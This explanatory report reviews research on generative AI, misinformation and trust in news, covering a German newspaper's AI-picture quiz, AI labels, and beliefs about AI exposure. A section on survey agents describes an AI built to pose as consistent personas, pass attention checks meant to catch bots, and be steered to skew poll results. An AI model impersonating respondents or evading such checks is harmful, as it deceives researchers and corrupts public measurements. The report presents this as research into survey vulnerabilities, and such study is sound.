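Experiments can separate AI's effect on trust from the effect of politics. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. In their experiment, 17,199 people took one of two short picture quizzes between February 25 and March 9, 2025. All but about 1,000 were subscribers.

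The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The control group saw three pairs of real news pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. The treatment group got 28% of its questions right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while the control group got 88% right.

The AI quiz moderately raised concern about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also reduced trust in every source the researchers asked about, but only by tiny amounts, which the table shows on a scale from 0 to 3.

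| Source | Average trust in the control group | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

Trust in the newspaper and the public broadcasters fell by an average of 0.021 points, and trust in the other four sources fell by 0.037. By this measure, the quiz slightly widened the gap between the sources these readers considered reliable and the rest. Campante and colleagues (2025) report a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, but that figure is for an index of all six sources. For each source alone, the fall was about 0.05 standard deviations.

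The researchers also tracked the browsing and subscriptions of about 6,000 participants. Taking the AI quiz rather than the control quiz increased visits to the newspaper's pages by about 2.5% over the next three days. The effect faded and was indistinguishable from zero from the sixth day on. It came almost entirely from people who already read the newspaper heavily.

After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI quiz group (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1 points). The published rates imply that about 89 people in that group had cancelled, compared with about 126 in the control group. That is nearly a third fewer cancellations, but the difference is only about 37 subscriptions.

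Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI adds errors to every source, but a good newspaper can filter some of them out. Suppose a newspaper has an error level of 1 and a social media platform has 3. AI adds 2 to the platform but only 0.5 to the newspaper, because its editors catch the rest. People trust both sources less because both are less accurate, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 2 to 3.5. If the editors caught none of the new errors, the newspaper's error level would rise to 3, its advantage would stay at 2, and in the model fewer people would want it.

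The participants were unusually loyal readers who had agreed to take a quiz from a newspaper they already trusted. The quiz may also have advertised the newspaper by reminding them why they pay for professional reporting. Readers without a source they trust might give up on the news after seeing the same pictures. One quiz can't measure the effect of seeing fakes every day for years.

A February 2026 survey with a different sample detected no effect on concern or trust. It couldn't have detected a rise in trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, because participants already gave the newspaper an average of 2.997 out of 3. It could have detected a fall, but the estimated effect was close to zero.

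A much larger trial should give a more precise answer about subscriptions. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups. One group received an email with an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, another received an email with an ordinary story, and the third received no email. The fieldwork ended in October 2025, but the registry lists no results. With 50,000 people in each group, the margin of error on retention after five months would be about a quarter as large as in the first experiment. However, if only one person in ten opened the email, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the trial could still fail to detect it.

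### AI labels and warnings about fakes

AI labels can lower trust in accurate articles. Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans real AI-generated news articles and told some of them that AI had produced the text. People trusted the labelled articles less, although they didn't rate them as less accurate or fair. The effect came mainly from people who already trusted the news more. It largely disappeared when the article listed its sources, which suggests that people were reacting partly to a lack of evidence they could check.

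Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect in 2024 with almost 5,000 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". Measured trust could therefore fall if publishers start to label honest uses of AI, even if what they publish doesn't change.

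General warnings have a similar problem. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to conditions that included a short video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney for political disinformation, and another on how they can use them for art. People who saw the videos called more online news false but were no better at telling true news from false.

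Tulin and colleagues separated these two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer one way. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones before a warning, and 60% of true headlines and 21% of false ones after it. The warning would look like a success in a test that used only false headlines. But people also reject more true headlines, so their overall accuracy falls from 70% to 69.5%, and their ability to tell true headlines from false ones is essentially unchanged.

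These results make it harder to identify what causes a decline in trust. News reports often carry warnings like those in the disinformation video, so hearing about AI fakes could lower people's trust even if they have never seen one. That would be a real harm from AI, but researchers couldn't find its cause by counting fakes.

The experiments also conflict on what people do when their trust falls. Altay and Gilardi's participants became less willing to share labelled headlines, while the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers visited the newspaper more. This may be because a label casts doubt on one article, which the reader can easily skip, while the picture quiz cast doubt on everything online and so gave readers a reason to return to the source they trusted most. The sharing result is also weaker evidence, because it comes from intentions stated in a survey rather than recorded visits.

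### What people believe about AI content online

In YouGov's survey, 46% of Americans said they see AI-generated information online every day, up from 36% a year earlier. Only 11% were very confident they could tell news written by people from news generated by AI.

The true share of people who see AI content every day is probably higher than the 46% who report it. Pew found signs of AI writing on 10% of English web pages in July 2026. Someone who opened ten random pages a day would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one such page. People don't choose pages at random, and prominent sites contain less AI text, but Google puts AI Overviews above the results of many ordinary searches, and AI images and videos add to people's exposure. Many people who don't report seeing AI content every day may not recognise it.

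People seem to underestimate their exposure to AI-generated content, but they also believe more about its effects than the evidence supports. Most Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues believed that AI had increased false statements online, but the team's small accuracy test did not confirm this. Surveys of belief are therefore a poor substitute for checking web pages directly.

Reported exposure to AI content and trust in the news have also risen together. The share of Americans who said they see AI-generated information every day grew by ten points in a year, while trust in national news rose by six points in Pew's surveys between September 2025 and September 2026. This counts against any simple rule that more AI content means less trust, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect, since trust might otherwise have risen further.

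### AI agents that answer surveys

AI can also corrupt the surveys that researchers use to measure trust. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online surveys as a consistent person with a given age, income and background. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless people and bots. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while many surveys pay a dollar or more. An operator could tell the agent to favour particular answers. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

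Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many survey respondents are agents. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, found that about a third of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended questions. Those were real people who wanted help with their writing, so the figure doesn't estimate how many responses are fully automated. It also relies on people admitting to something that researchers usually forbid.

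The risk depends on how a survey finds its participants:

- **Opt-in online panels** are the most exposed, because anyone can sign up, and one operator might create many accounts. YouGov's trust survey uses such a panel, and the *Digital News Report* relies on similar ones.
- **Online panels with random recruitment** are safer. Pew invites people at randomly chosen addresses, so an operator can't enrol a thousand invented people. A genuine member could still let an agent fill in the answers.
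- **Telephone surveys** are probably the safest for now. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) interviewed 1,001 randomly chosen adults by telephone. An AI voice could answer such a call, but its operator would need to control one of the few numbers that Gallup happened to dial.

A small share of AI agents among a survey's respondents could produce a misleading trend, especially in the gap between trust in reliable and unreliable sources. Suppose 56% of people trust national news and 37% trust social media, as in Pew's survey of September 2025. If agents replaced 5% of respondents in a similar survey, and every agent gave the sensible-sounding answer that it trusts the news but not social media, measured trust in the news would rise to about 58%. The gap would grow from 19 to 23 points, almost as much as the real survey's change over the following year. Pollsters could check for this by asking the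 same questions by telephone and in an opt-in panel, and tracking whether the difference between the two sets of answers grows.

Records of behaviour avoid much of this problem. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could check its survey results against visits and paid subscriptions, which are harder and more expensive to fake than survey answers.

### Whether trust can give early warning

Average trust is a lagging indicator of pollution. People change their opinion of a source only after it has published errors and they have noticed or heard about them. Even then, the change may be too small to see. The quiz in Germany reduced trust in the newspaper by less than 1% of its average score, while ordinary political events have moved Americans' trust by ten points or more.

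A fall in trust might still predict later harms, such as lost readers and income. The German experiment is evidence against this for trusted newspapers. A publisher who looked only at the survey answers would have expected more cancellations, but there were fewer. Subscriptions and repeat visits would be better warning signs for that publisher. Nobody ran the same test on weaker outlets, whose readers have less reason to stay.

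The gap in trust between reliable and unreliable sources measures damage better than average trust does, but it probably also changes late. People's opinions of well-known outlets rest on years of experience and on party loyalty. In YouGov's survey, net trust in CNN was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the ranking of outlets has changed little since 2022.

A repeated test with real headlines would have the best chance of giving early warning. Every few months, researchers could show a random sample of people a new set of true and false headlines, without naming the outlets, and ask which ones they believe. If people started to reject true headlines more often, that could reveal growing cynicism before they changed their minds about a newspaper they had read for years. Both the true and the false headlines would have to stay about as hard to judge from one round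 to the next, because otherwise a month of unusually strange news would look like a collapse in trust.
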